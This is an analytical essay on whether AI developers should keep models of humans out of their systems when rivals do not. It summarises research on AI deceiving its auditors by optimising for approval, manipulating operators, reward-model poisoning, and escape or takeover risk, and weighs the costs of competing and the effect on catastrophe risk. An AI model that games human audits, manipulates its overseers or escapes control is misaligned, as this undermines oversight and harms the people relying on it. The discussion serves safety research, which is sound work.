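# Keeping human models out of AI when rival developers do not

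## What would a developer give up by keeping models of humans out of its AI?

An AI system that learns from people's writing, choices or ratings also picks up information about people. In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, a *human model* is the part of that information that lets the system predict or imitate what people want, approve of, believe or do. Most researchers consider human models useful, because a system would struggle to do what people want without some idea of what that is. A minority worries that a system able to predict people would also be well equipped to deceive and manipulate them, and suggests building advanced AI that knows as little about people as possible.

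No leading AI company has publicly committed to keeping models of humans out of its AI. A company that did would give up most of its current training data, many of its ways of correcting its systems, and the chat assistants it sells. Its competitors could keep all of these and continue building the kind of system it was worried about.

### Why a system that knows people is harder to check

An early version of the idea appears on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that carries out limited tasks and may reason freely about objects and technology, but may model minds only with an approved class of models. The name recalls behaviorism, B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, whose members avoided talk of inner mental life.

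Ramana Kumar, a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the fuller argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They distinguish what people actually want, on reflection, from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approval or a quick look at a plan that seems fine. A human model, in their sense, captures those procedures and not what people actually want. Their example is a machine-learning model that predicts very accurately whether people would say yes or no to a description of some outcome. Kumar and Garrabrant also count models that imitate how people think or behave, even where nobody set out to capture preferences.

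Suppose engineers have a very capable AI and want it to design the mass transit system of a new city. They aren't certain it is safe, so they first run it in a sandbox sealed off from the world, using data about an invented city and then about stranger ones. It produces sensible-looking designs, with metrics and arguments attached. Should they now run it on the real city?

Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether engineers can trust a design that looks good to them depends a good deal on what the system knows. If it knows about traffic and tunnels but nothing about the engineers, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it has also learned what engineers approve of, it could aim for either a good design or one they will approve, and the sandbox test measures only approval. The engineers should expect to be fooled wherever a convincing bad design is easier to come up with than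 a good one.

Some invented numbers make the point concrete. Let half of all candidate designs be good, and let the engineers approve every good one. If the system knows nothing about them, perhaps one bad design in ten happens to slip past. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an approved design is good is then

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.91$$

If the system has learned what wins approval, and eight bad designs in ten slip past, the chance falls to

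$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.56$$

Kumar and Garrabrant argue that an audit becomes less useful as the mutual information between a system's outputs and the human judgement that audits them increases. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. They compare such a system to a student who prepares from past exam papers instead of from the material.

Leaving out human models does not make the audit fully independent. Engineers who keep rejecting odd designs and debugging the system are also selecting for designs that pass their checks. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts once per round of debugging, whereas a system with a human model can optimise for approval whenever it is running.

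### The other dangers, and how solid they are

The weakened audit is one of six dangers that they describe:

- Less independent audits: human judgement is a poor check on a system that has learned to predict human judgement.
- Wrongly encoded values: a bug could leave the system pursuing a distorted version of what people care about, which might be far worse than having it pursue some abstract puzzle.
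- Manipulation: a good psychological model helps a system to find the mistakes people make, the loopholes they overlook and the behaviour that wins them over.
- Threats: if a system holds an accurate record of human values and acts on it, outsiders can extort it by threatening those values.
- Mind crime: a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and its operators might mistreat it without knowing (the term is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's).
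- Unexpected agents: a system that predicts goal-seeking people may end up with goal-seeking parts of its own.

Concerns about mind crime and unexpected agents depend on the further claim that modelling human preferences tends to produce something human-like inside the machine. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves think human models raise the risk of unexpected agents only a little.

There is some small-scale evidence for the risk of encoding human values wrongly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a coding error at OpenAI that flipped the sign of the reward for a language model being trained on human ratings. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the error also flipped a penalty meant to keep the text natural. The result, which the researchers called "maximally bad output", was fluent text optimised for the opposite of what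 the raters wanted.

A more recent experiment concerns reward models, AI systems that learn from people's comparisons and then score another AI's answers during its training. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that 1,000 harmful preference pairs from a single domain were enough to invert a state-of-the-art reward model's preferences in seven other domains. The experimenters did this damage on purpose, and neither result shows that a system without human models would fail safely. But in both cases a small change inverted a record of human preferences, which can't happen in a system that holds no such record.

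Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted the premise, arguing in a comment under the Arbital entry that if an AI causes trouble only once it starts thinking about people, something is already deeply wrong with it and will probably surface in some other way. Kumar and Garrabrant do not claim to have settled the matter. They asked for more research on safe systems without human models, but did not ask any company to stop building systems with them. They added that a developer should probably choose early. If human models are a good idea, it is important to build them very well, and if they are a bad idea, it is best to have none.

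### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) gives the most concrete design for a system of this sort. Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, called it STEM AI. The developer trains a model purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The developer then uses transparency tools, which inspect what goes on inside a neural network, to check that the model is not modelling anything else. This check matters because a capable model might infer facts about people that were not in its training data. If both steps succeed, the model should be much less able to trick its operators than one that models human behaviour in detail.

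Hubinger thinks the best possible solver of science problems would likely still adopt goals that put it in conflict with humans, such as acquiring resources, so the safety of STEM AI depends on training not producing such a solver in practice. Even in a sandbox, a model that considers only scientific problems could create another model that considers people. He thinks developers could prevent this either by stopping the model from developing any internal process that searches for ways to reach a goal, or by ensuring that any such process considers only the immediate step and not later consequences. He hopes both would be easier to enforce on a model that never has to represent humans.

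Hubinger says that work on problems such as protein folding and nanotechnology might bring enormous economic gains without any knowledge of people, though limiting a system to such problems could make it much less useful. He is more troubled that STEM AI is the only one of his 11 proposals that cannot help with alignment research, since aligning an AI with humans requires thinking about humans. Its discoveries could therefore make powerful AI easier to build without making it easier to build safely.

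A developer would lose familiar safety methods too. Kumar and Garrabrant reviewed the main research programmes of their day and found human modelling in the basic setup of each. These programmes include debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and value learning, in which a system infers what people want from evidence about them. Some of the technical results might carry over if an algorithm replaced the human judge. The developer could still use work on sealing systems off, interrupting them safely, and measuring their side effects.

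The developer would also give up an AI that can follow vague instructions. Someone who asks a chat assistant for a good transit plan relies on it to know that passengers dislike walking far and that people don't want a station in a cemetery. Users of a system without human models would have to write all of that down, and written specifications usually leave out something people care about.

### Data, tasks and feedback

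STEM AI combines several restrictions that a developer could adopt separately. Information about people can reach a system through its training data, its tasks, and the feedback on its performance.

A developer could restrict only the training data. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI that learns in a computer-generated virtual environment is much less likely to develop human models than one that learns from human text and video. The transit planner could learn only from computer-generated cities. But its task would still be to move people around, and if human planners scored every design, it would still learn what they like.

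A company could instead restrict only the model's tasks. For example, it could take a model trained on the whole public web, use it only for protein design, and have biologists grade its answers. The model's tasks would not involve people, but it would still have learned a great deal about them from the web. This approach is close to another of Hubinger's 11 proposals, narrow reward modelling, in which an agent stays inside one domain but learns there from human feedback.

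The third option keeps the same data and tasks but removes the human graders. A developer could train on the web, sell a general chat assistant, and reward it only when a program confirms that a proof is valid or that code passes its tests. Raters' preferences would not shape the assistant directly, but it would still have been trained on a vast amount of text about what people find persuasive.

So a company that says it has "removed human feedback" may have removed little of the information about humans that its AI learns from. Even a developer that restricts all three cannot expect to remove all of it, because the choice of puzzles reveals something about whoever chose them.

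### How far today's systems are from the proposal

The leading systems of 2026 meet none of the three restrictions. The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose AI to publish a summary of their training data, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) illustrates how far such systems are from meeting the restrictions. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), including text from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. It also reports over a million hours of audio, some of it conversation, and over a billion images, some of them of people. Subject to privacy settings, it may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. It also worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work.

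Anthropic (2026) gives a similar account of Claude Opus 5, saying that its crawlers may have encountered most forms of publicly available online data between March 2024 and July 2026. *GPAI Training Transparency*, an assessment of 80 such summaries by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found many vague or incomplete. Even so, there is little doubt that these models learn from what people write.

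Human feedback is just as common. According to *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, reward models help supervise most modern language model development. The tasks also involve people. ChatGPT is designed to hold conversations, and Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on professional work, healthcare and use in many languages.

Narrow systems come much closer to working without models of humans. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned by playing against itself, without records of human games. Nobody has shown that the same approach can produce an AI that does research across the sciences, and how much capability a developer would lose by trying is a separate question.

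### Who might hold back

How much the restriction achieves may depend on who accepts it. Here, a *restrained developer* is a company or state that keeps human models out of its advanced AI, and a *rival* is a competing company or state that does not accept the restriction. Four patterns of adoption are worth distinguishing.

If Anthropic trained its next model only on mathematics and physics while OpenAI and other developers carried on as before, Anthropic's customers could immediately switch to a competitor.

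An American law, for example, could require OpenAI, Anthropic and every other developer in the country to keep human models out of their AI. None of them would then lose ground to another, but developers in China could continue using human models.

If all developers but one kept human models out of their AI, the remaining company or government would have the market for conversational AI to itself, even though the restriction would look close to success.

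Alternatively, a common rule could require every relevant developer to keep human models out of its AI. No developer would then lose to a rival by leaving them out, but someone would have to negotiate the rule and check that developers obey it.

Real cases could be messier than this, since a rival might accept the limit on feedback, say, and refuse the one on data.

Two objections apply whenever only some developers adopt the common rule. One is that partial adoption is pointless. If the danger comes from capable systems that can model people, it remains as long as anyone builds them, and a developer that holds back ensures only that it does not build the dangerous system itself.

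The other is that a developer who keeps human models out when its rivals do not is at a disadvantage, and this may do harm. The developer may fall behind, lose customers and influence, and leave the most powerful systems to those who worry least about them. Christiano raised the loss of effectiveness in the same comment on the behaviorist genie. He wrote that he would find it shocking if people accepted so large a loss for the sake of safety, and he thought it would take either a very well-coordinated world or a well-coordinated group that had taken control of the world.

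## How much danger is left if only some developers hold back?

Some of the dangers that Kumar and Garrabrant describe fall mainly on the developer that builds the system, so a developer can avoid them by leaving out human models even if no one else does. A catastrophe would endanger everyone, whoever built the system. The objection that partial adoption is pointless assumes that all the dangers of human models are of that kind.

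### Who bears each danger

Weaker audits are the clearest example of a danger that one developer can reduce alone. When the engineers check their AI's transit plan, how far they can trust the result depends on what that AI knows about them, not on what rivals build. The developer and its customers therefore get the full benefit of a more independent audit, even if every other developer refuses the restriction.

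A developer that keeps human models out of its AI, even if its rivals do not, has less reason to fear that its own AI will manipulate its operators or, as *Thoughts on Human Models* adds, hide what it is doing and break into supposedly secure systems. But rivals' AI could still manipulate the developer's staff, since it can write to them like anyone else.

An extortionist cannot use human values against an AI that has no record of them. But if a rival's AI has such a record, the extortionist can threaten that AI instead, and carrying out the threat may hurt people who have nothing to do with either developer.

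The victims of mind crime would be the simulated people themselves, if such simulations can suffer at all. The harm adds up across systems, so one developer can reduce it by holding back even if the others don't. If four developers would each have run a thousand suffering simulations and one runs none, there are a thousand fewer. The reduction is smaller if customers move to a rival whose AI then runs more simulations.

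A catastrophe, such as an AI escaping human control and killing most of humanity, would harm everyone, regardless of who built the AI. Wrongly encoded values, manipulation and unexpected agents could each lead to one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical model of a race to build AI that far surpasses people at all economically relevant work. In the model, a catastrophe harms the winner and the losers alike.

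Economists call protection against such a disaster a *public good* because everyone benefits from it, including those who do nothing to provide it, and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished public goods whose supply depends on the sum of all contributions from those that depend only on the largest or only on the smallest. The economist Scott Barrett applied the same distinction to problems between countries in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). How much one developer's restraint achieves depends heavily on which of these patterns the risk from AI would follow, and nobody knows which it would be.

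### If every system adds to the risk

Barrett points out that it does not matter where countries cut greenhouse gas emissions, because only the total counts. A country that acts alone therefore does some good, in proportion to how much it cuts.

AI risk would work in much the same way if each developer's system had its own separate chance of causing a catastrophe. Take three developers, each with a 10% chance over some period. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the other examples below.) If the three risks are independent, the world escapes only if all three systems turn out to be safe, so the chance of a catastrophe is

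$$1 - 0.90^3 = 27.1\%$$

Now suppose that one developer removes human models from its AI and its risk falls to 2%. It does not fall to zero because, as Hubinger warned, a very capable AI trained only on science could still seek resources at people's expense. The total becomes

$$1 - 0.98 \times 0.90^2 = 20.6\%$$

If all three developers do the same, it becomes

$$1 - 0.98^3 = 5.9\%$$

If all three developers held back, the risk would fall by 21.2 percentage points. One developer holding back alone would cut it by 6.5 points, about 31% of that reduction.

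That is slightly less than a third because the developer's restraint makes a difference only if neither rival causes a catastrophe. The chance of that is 0.90 × 0.90, or 81%, and 81% of an 8-point improvement is 6.5 points. If the rivals were far more dangerous, at 50% each, the same restraint would cut the total by only 2 points, from 77.5% to 75.5%. Restraint also achieves more as others join in. The second developer to hold back cuts the total by 7.1 points and the third by 7.7.

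So far the example assumes that the rivals carry on exactly as before. But a developer without human models has no chat assistant to sell, and its customers will look for one elsewhere. Suppose the two rivals grow as a result and their risk rises to 12% each. The total is then

$$1 - 0.98 \times 0.88^2 = 24.1\%$$

The developer now achieves only about 14% of the full reduction. Barrett describes the same problem with pollution. When countries cut their emissions, their own industry's costs rise, production shifts to countries that have not cut theirs, and emissions there go up. Rivals may also work faster in response. In the formal model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), competing labs offset part of any gain in safety by racing faster.

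Even where restraint does some good, the developer that holds back gets only a small part of the benefit. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, expect companies to spend too little on safety for this reason, since each pays its own costs and can benefit from what others spend. They add that a great power may still gain enough to provide some safety on its own. A government that cares about the survival of all its citizens has more reason to hold back than a company that cares about its profits.

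### If one careless developer is enough

Health workers had to eliminate smallpox from every country to eradicate it, because an outbreak in one could have spread to the others. Barrett calls eradication a weakest-link public good. Another of his examples is antibiotic resistance, since a country that prescribes antibiotics carefully can still import resistant bacteria from one that does not.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, applies the idea to AI. In his model, each developer chooses how much to let its AI do independently. More freedom makes the AI a stronger competitor, but beyond some threshold it causes a catastrophe that hits every developer. The threshold is the same for all of them, and nobody knows where it lies. The chance of a catastrophe is then

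$$F(x_{\max})$$

where $x_{\max}$ is the most freedom that any developer allows, and $F(x)$ is the chance that the threshold lies at or below $x$. If a cautious developer becomes more cautious, $x_{\max}$ does not change, so the risk does not change either. Only the most reckless developer can reduce the risk by acting alone, and only down to the level of the next most reckless.

Polborn's model is about independence, but the same reasoning would apply to human models if any sufficiently capable AI could deceive its overseers once it knew enough about people.

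Suppose the three developers again each have a 10% risk, but a single unknown fact determines whether all three systems are safe or all three are dangerous. The total risk is then 10%, not 27.1%. If one developer reduces its own risk to 2%, the total stays at 10%, because its two rivals still have a 10% risk. The total falls to 2% only if all three developers make the same reduction.

Correlation therefore lowers the total risk but also gives a developer less reason to hold back alone. How strongly the risks are correlated depends on what goes wrong. A coding error like the one that flipped the reward at OpenAI affects one company's system at a time, so the risks from such errors are close to independent. But if human models tend to make very capable AI deceptive, every rival that uses them will have the same problem. Someone who thinks fully independent and fully correlated risks are equally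 likely should expect one developer holding back alone to achieve about 22% of the full reduction, provided its customers do not move to rivals.

Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about weakest-link problems, because people are less tempted to leave the work to others when no one else can make up for a missing contribution. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this prediction with volunteers in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* and found strong support for it. Barrett similarly argues that the last country with smallpox has a very strong reason to eliminate it, because it can then stop vaccinating.

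In Polborn's model, an AI developer that takes more risk is more likely to beat its competitors, whereas no country gained an advantage over its neighbours by keeping smallpox. Polborn concludes that much of Hirshleifer's optimism is unwarranted when developers compete.

### If only the most capable system matters

The first very capable AI might determine what happens to everyone else, for example if its owner uses it to stop rivals from building their own. Polborn contrasts his model with one by Armstrong and colleagues (2016), in which all other teams stop once one succeeds, so only the winner's care affects the risk.

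If the danger comes only from the developer that finishes first, one developer's restraint reduces it only if that developer is first. Suppose three developers are equally likely to be first, and each would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it were. If one cuts its own risk to 2%, the overall risk falls from 10% to 7.3%, a third of the reduction that all three could achieve. But an AI without human models may well take longer to build or be less capable. If the developer's chance of being first drops from one in three to one in ten, the overall risk is 9.2%, and its restraint achieves only a tenth of the full reduction.

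A clear leader that keeps its lead could cut the risk from 10% to 2% by itself. A developer with no chance of being first achieves nothing by holding back. A leader that falls behind because of the restriction could make the risk worse. If it would have carried a 10% risk with human models and the rival that overtakes it carries 20%, the restriction has doubled the risk.

This differs somewhat from what economists call a best-shot public good, whose supply depends on the largest single contribution. Barrett's example is the polio vaccine, which researchers in the United States developed for Americans and people around the world now use. The AI equivalent would be a safety technique that one developer discovers and publishes. A developer that holds back is poorly placed to provide many such techniques because STEM AI cannot help with alignment research, but the developer could publish what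 it learns about building useful AI without human models. Its rivals might be happy to leave the work to it. Hirshleifer expected people to under-contribute most to best-shot goods, and his experiments with Harrison found that they did.

### How persuasive rivals' systems already are

A restrained developer changes only its own AI. Its staff, customers and government can still receive messages from a rival's AI that knows a lot about people. There is now good evidence of how persuasive such an AI can be.

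*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated the proposal again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI persuaders were commercial models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

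The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still changed opinions more than they or any other group did. The table gives each group's effect on opinions compared with the control group, in points on the 100-point scale.

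| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Effect on opinions | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. They were still 4.1 points behind afterwards, and their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

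The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims closely tracked how persuasive the conversations were. Whether the claims were true mattered less, and participants were largely unable to tell.

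In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. An assistant that someone talks to every day might have more lasting influence, but the experiments did not test this. They also relied on paid volunteers who agreed to a fairly long chat with a stranger, which most people would not do with a political campaign.

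It is less clear how much human models contributed to the result. The AI's advantage seems to have come from producing many claims quickly, not from special insight into the person it was talking to. The researchers had also told the AI to rely on information, so the experiments show little about how well it could exploit someone's weaknesses. An AI trained only on mathematics could not have taken part, because it would not know English or British politics, but one trained on the web would know both even without human ratings. A developer that restricts only human feedback might therefore still build a very persuasive system.

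### Defending against them

Many defences against persuasion and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information) do not require an AI that understands people. Suppose a rival's AI writes to an engineer, pretends to be her manager and asks for a copy of the company's model. If the company requires a cryptographic signature for such requests, it makes no difference how convincing the message is. If copying the model also requires approval from two other people, persuading the engineer is not enough. A system trained only on mathematics could help design the cryptography.

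Hackenburg and colleagues note that identity checks already limit whom an AI can reach online, and they expect platforms to tighten these checks as AI improves. Their results suggest that platforms could also use a simpler kind of defence, limiting the length and frequency of messages, without having to understand what the messages say. An AI under those limits would still be about as persuasive as a well-coached champion debater, but no longer more persuasive.

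These measures protect a company's secrets better than they protect public opinion. A voter cannot ask for a signature before considering an argument, and an identity check does not stop a lobbyist who gives her real name and lets an AI write her letters. Labels may not help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labeling a message as AI-written does not make it less persuasive.

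Other defences do need human models. A filter that recognises flattery, false urgency or a scam in ordinary language needs some model of how people write and what influences them. Checking facts in bulk also requires software, because nobody can look up 37 claims during a 14-minute chat. The researchers used an automated system to extract the claims and search the web for evidence. A tool that can process ordinary language well enough to do this has almost certainly learned about people too.

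A restrained developer could still use some such tools. It could keep human models out of its most advanced AI and screen its email with an older, weaker language model. But a weak filter may miss what a stronger AI writes, and buying a better one from a rival would mean trusting the kind of system the developer was trying to avoid.

### Is it pointless to hold back alone?

A critic could combine several of these problems to argue that restraint by only some developers would deprive the world of some useful AI and leave it about as dangerous as before. The developers who volunteer for a burdensome restriction are likely to be the most cautious, and their systems were probably the least dangerous to begin with. If one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, their restraint would not prevent it. If only the most capable system matters, they may lose the lead, and their caution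 would then make no difference. Their customers move to less careful companies, and their staff still have to deal with rivals' persuasive AI.

Even a small reduction in risk matters. In the example with independent risks, the total fell from 27.1% to 24.1% even after customers had moved to the two rivals. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, that three-point reduction means about 240 million fewer expected deaths. To dismiss it, the critic has to be confident that the risks are almost perfectly correlated, or that the restrained developer had no chance of building the system that matters. Even if the critic is right about catastrophe, the developer still has an AI that it can audit more reliably.

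The reply does not show that the reduction is worth the sacrifice, and it works only if the total risk falls. If the same shift of customers raised each rival's risk to about 13.75% instead of 12%, the total would return to 27.1%, the same as if nobody had held back. Any larger increase would make the total risk higher than that.

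## How far does a developer fall behind without human models?

Customers will leave a developer that avoids human models only if its rivals sell something noticeably better. A chat assistant without human models would lose customers at once. It is much harder to say how far a program for proving theorems or designing drugs would fall behind. That depends on whether today's best systems are good at such work because they model people or because they were trained on so much human writing about other subjects.

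### How much a useful AI has to know

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who later worked at DeepMind, replied to *Thoughts on Human Models* in 2019 with an argument that avoiding human models must cost a lot of performance. An AI could do an enormous number of things, and people would want hardly any of them. Something has to pick out the right ones. Shah measures the information this takes in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. To pick one behaviour out of $N$ equally likely ones takes

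$$\log_2 N$$

bits, so 10 bits are enough for about a thousand possibilities and 20 for about a million.

The AI also has to interpret the information correctly. A rule such as "prefer plans with few side effects" contains only a few bits of information. Shah worried that an AI under a very strict rule of this kind would treat the rule as a full description of what people want and never do anything.

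The most useful AI would therefore be the one that has the most information about what people want and interprets it correctly. But such an AI would understand people well enough to model them, whether or not anyone intended it to, so the dangers of human models would return. A developer who wants to avoid those dangers has to give the AI less information about what people want and accept a limit on how useful it can be. Shah illustrated the gap in usefulness by comparing the Siri of 2019 with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

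This argument is much stronger for some tasks than for others. It takes about 66,000 bits to pick out a 10,000-character mathematical proof written with 100 different symbols from every other string of that length, but nobody has to supply those bits. The developer supplies the theorem and a proof checker, a program that checks whether each step follows from the ones before. A computer could eventually find the proof by trying every string, but this would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. The AI has to search more efficiently, and it can do that while knowing almost nothing about people.

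The transit system is different. If planners must choose 20 station sites out of 1,000, they have about $3 \times 10^{41}$ options, and settling on one takes 138 bits of information. Geology and engineering supply some of it. Planners can also easily write down that passengers care about travel times and reliability. It is harder to write down how far an elderly passenger will walk in the rain, or whether a faster commute is worth two years of lost trade for the shops along the route. Suppose the planners state 30 preferences like these, and each rules out half of the remaining designs. That cuts the options by a factor of about a billion, but leaves about $3 \times 10^{32}$. An AI without human models can compare those on cost and speed, but it can't tell which ones residents would hate.

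The 30 preferences also show a weakness in Shah's argument, because an AI could learn all of them without learning how to deceive an engineer. Shah considers how much information about people an AI has, but the danger also depends on what that information is. His conclusion is hard to avoid for an AI that has to be good at everything people want. An AI that only plans transit may need far less information than manipulating someone would require, though nobody has measured how much less.

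Kumar and Garrabrant concede two difficulties that support the same conclusion as Shah's argument. One is that written specifications tend to be incomplete. Developers increasingly let the machine work out what people meant, and Kumar and Garrabrant could not see how to automate that step without modelling people.

The other difficulty is that even if the objective were perfectly clear, modelling people might still be the best way to do some kinds of work. A developer that wants to automate a human skill may need to copy parts of how people think, and those parts may contain a lot of information about what people want. For example, an AI that learns to plan construction projects by imitating experienced engineers will also learn what kind of plan engineers find reassuring.

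### Slower to build, or less useful once built

Hubinger separates two ways in which a safer kind of AI can fail to compete. *Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead could build it without losing that lead. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. A STEM AI that takes five years to build when a rival's system takes two falls short on training competitiveness. Even if it were finished on the same day as the rival's system, it would fall short on performance competitiveness if it couldn't answer a customer's email.

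He leaves the training question open for STEM AI because the answer depends on how hard scientific problems are for machine learning compared with language or robotics. By 2020 researchers had made significant progress on theorem proving and protein folding, but he could not tell whether the same techniques would keep up on harder problems.

Hubinger's paper also suggests a reason for pessimism. In reinforcement learning, an AI learns by trial and error from rewards. This can take far more data than learning to predict text, and a realistic environment to practise in may be expensive to simulate. A developer that trains on human behaviour may avoid some of this expense, because the AI can learn to pursue goals by imitating people. A restrained developer would have to pay for the trial and error.

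Hubinger considers performance one of the biggest obstacles, although he thinks using advanced AI for science alone could bring greater gains than any other form of it. So his answer depends on what the developer wants advanced AI for. A drug company might give up very little, but a company that hopes to automate office work would lose nearly all of its market.

### Learning to reason from people or from scratch

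Both questions depend partly on whether an AI can learn to reason well without human examples. Shah and Garrabrant discussed this in 2021. Shah thought it almost certain that AI could do some scientific work better than people without modelling them, and gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. But he would have bet against such an AI reasoning well across the sciences in general. Without human examples, he said, developers would need something like evolution to discover how to reason. Learning this from people seemed so much easier that he expected it to be the best approach in most cases.

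Garrabrant replied that developers could avoid running a big evolution. People know some things about how to make good decisions, and developers could build that knowledge into a system without training it on people. He was not very worried that this would leak information about humans. He also doubted that how people actually make decisions is a much better guide than their ideas about how they should make them. Shah disagreed, though he said he was not confident. He thought that every bit of good decision-making a developer specifies speeds up learning, and that methods based on human examples supply a great many bits.

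Garrabrant hoped that developers could turn parts of science into problems that, like the game of Go, a computer could in principle solve by brute force, and then train an AI to solve them efficiently. He admitted that he didn't know how to get from there to something like a reliable brain scanner.

He also pointed out that learning from scratch carries its own safety risk, since the system may develop an alien way of reasoning that engineers struggle to follow. Developers can keep a system's reasoning closer to their own by marking each step as well as the final answer, but the marks carry information about the people who give them. Shah guessed, with numbers made up for illustration, that marking the steps would multiply the human information in a physics AI by ten but add only about 1% in a marketing AI, which would already be full of it. If he is roughly right, a restrained developer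 in physics would have good reason to give up step-by-step marking, even though it is a useful training method.

### Specialised programs and general ones

AlphaGo Zero is the best historical example of an AI that did better without human data. The original AlphaGo had started from records of human games. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, put its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, at about 3,700 and AlphaGo Zero's at more than 5,000. (Both work at Sequoia Capital, which has invested in a new company led by David Silver, the researcher behind both programs.) Under the standard Elo formula, a player who is 1,300 points weaker has an expected score of

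$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{1300/400}} \approx 0.0006$$

or about one win in 1,800 games. DeepMind also changed the program's design between the two versions, so the human games do not account for the whole difference. But AlphaGo Zero clearly didn't need them.

Go suits this approach unusually well because its rules define the winner exactly and a computer can play millions of games against itself without any outside input. A biologist, by contrast, has to run a trial to find out whether a drug works.

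AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had worked out in laboratories over decades, since it could not learn by playing against itself. Those data describe proteins rather than people, and a protein's shape doesn't depend on what anyone wants. A developer could therefore use a great deal of human work without giving its AI much of a human model.

In mathematics, specialised programs had an early lead but lost it to general language models. DeepMind's AlphaProof won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*. It reached the silver-medal standard together with a separate geometry program, and wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. AlphaProof still relied on human text, since DeepMind built it on a pretrained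 language model and people had to translate the olympiad's problems into Lean. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported a gold-medal score from a general language model that read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary English.

General models have gone much further since then. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #189* that OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics in October 2026. The model had an average budget of about three hours of heavy computing per problem.

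*We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists several more claims from a single week in late November. An Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture about the limits of computation within five hours of each other. A Stanford physicist posted a proposal about quantum gravity after months of work with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bauschard urges caution about these claims, and mathematicians will need time to check the proofs. Still, both companies build their models on vast amounts of human writing, and no project that avoids human writing has reported anything comparable.

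This is strong evidence about which approach currently works best, but weaker evidence about what is possible, because AI companies have put far more money and talent into general language models than into successors of AlphaGo Zero. Mathematics also doesn't represent all of science. Google's MetNet models, for example, predict the weather from measurements, and human writing would add little to those forecasts.

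### Attempts to do without human data

Several current projects promise to learn without human data. They differ a lot in how far they do so.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write its own exercises. The model proposes a short computer program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model then has to either predict the output from the program and input, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. The computer checks the answer, so this stage needs no human-written problems or human graders.

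The model also earns a reward for proposing exercises of the right difficulty. If it solves an exercise in a fraction $\bar{r}$ of its attempts, the reward for having proposed it is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An exercise scores 0.75 if the model solves it in two out of eight attempts. It scores zero if the model always or never solves it, because the model would learn little from it.

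One version of the method improved by an average of 15.2 points on mathematics tests, although all its exercises were about code. Across mathematics and coding, the best version scored an average of 1.8 points higher than earlier models that had trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples.

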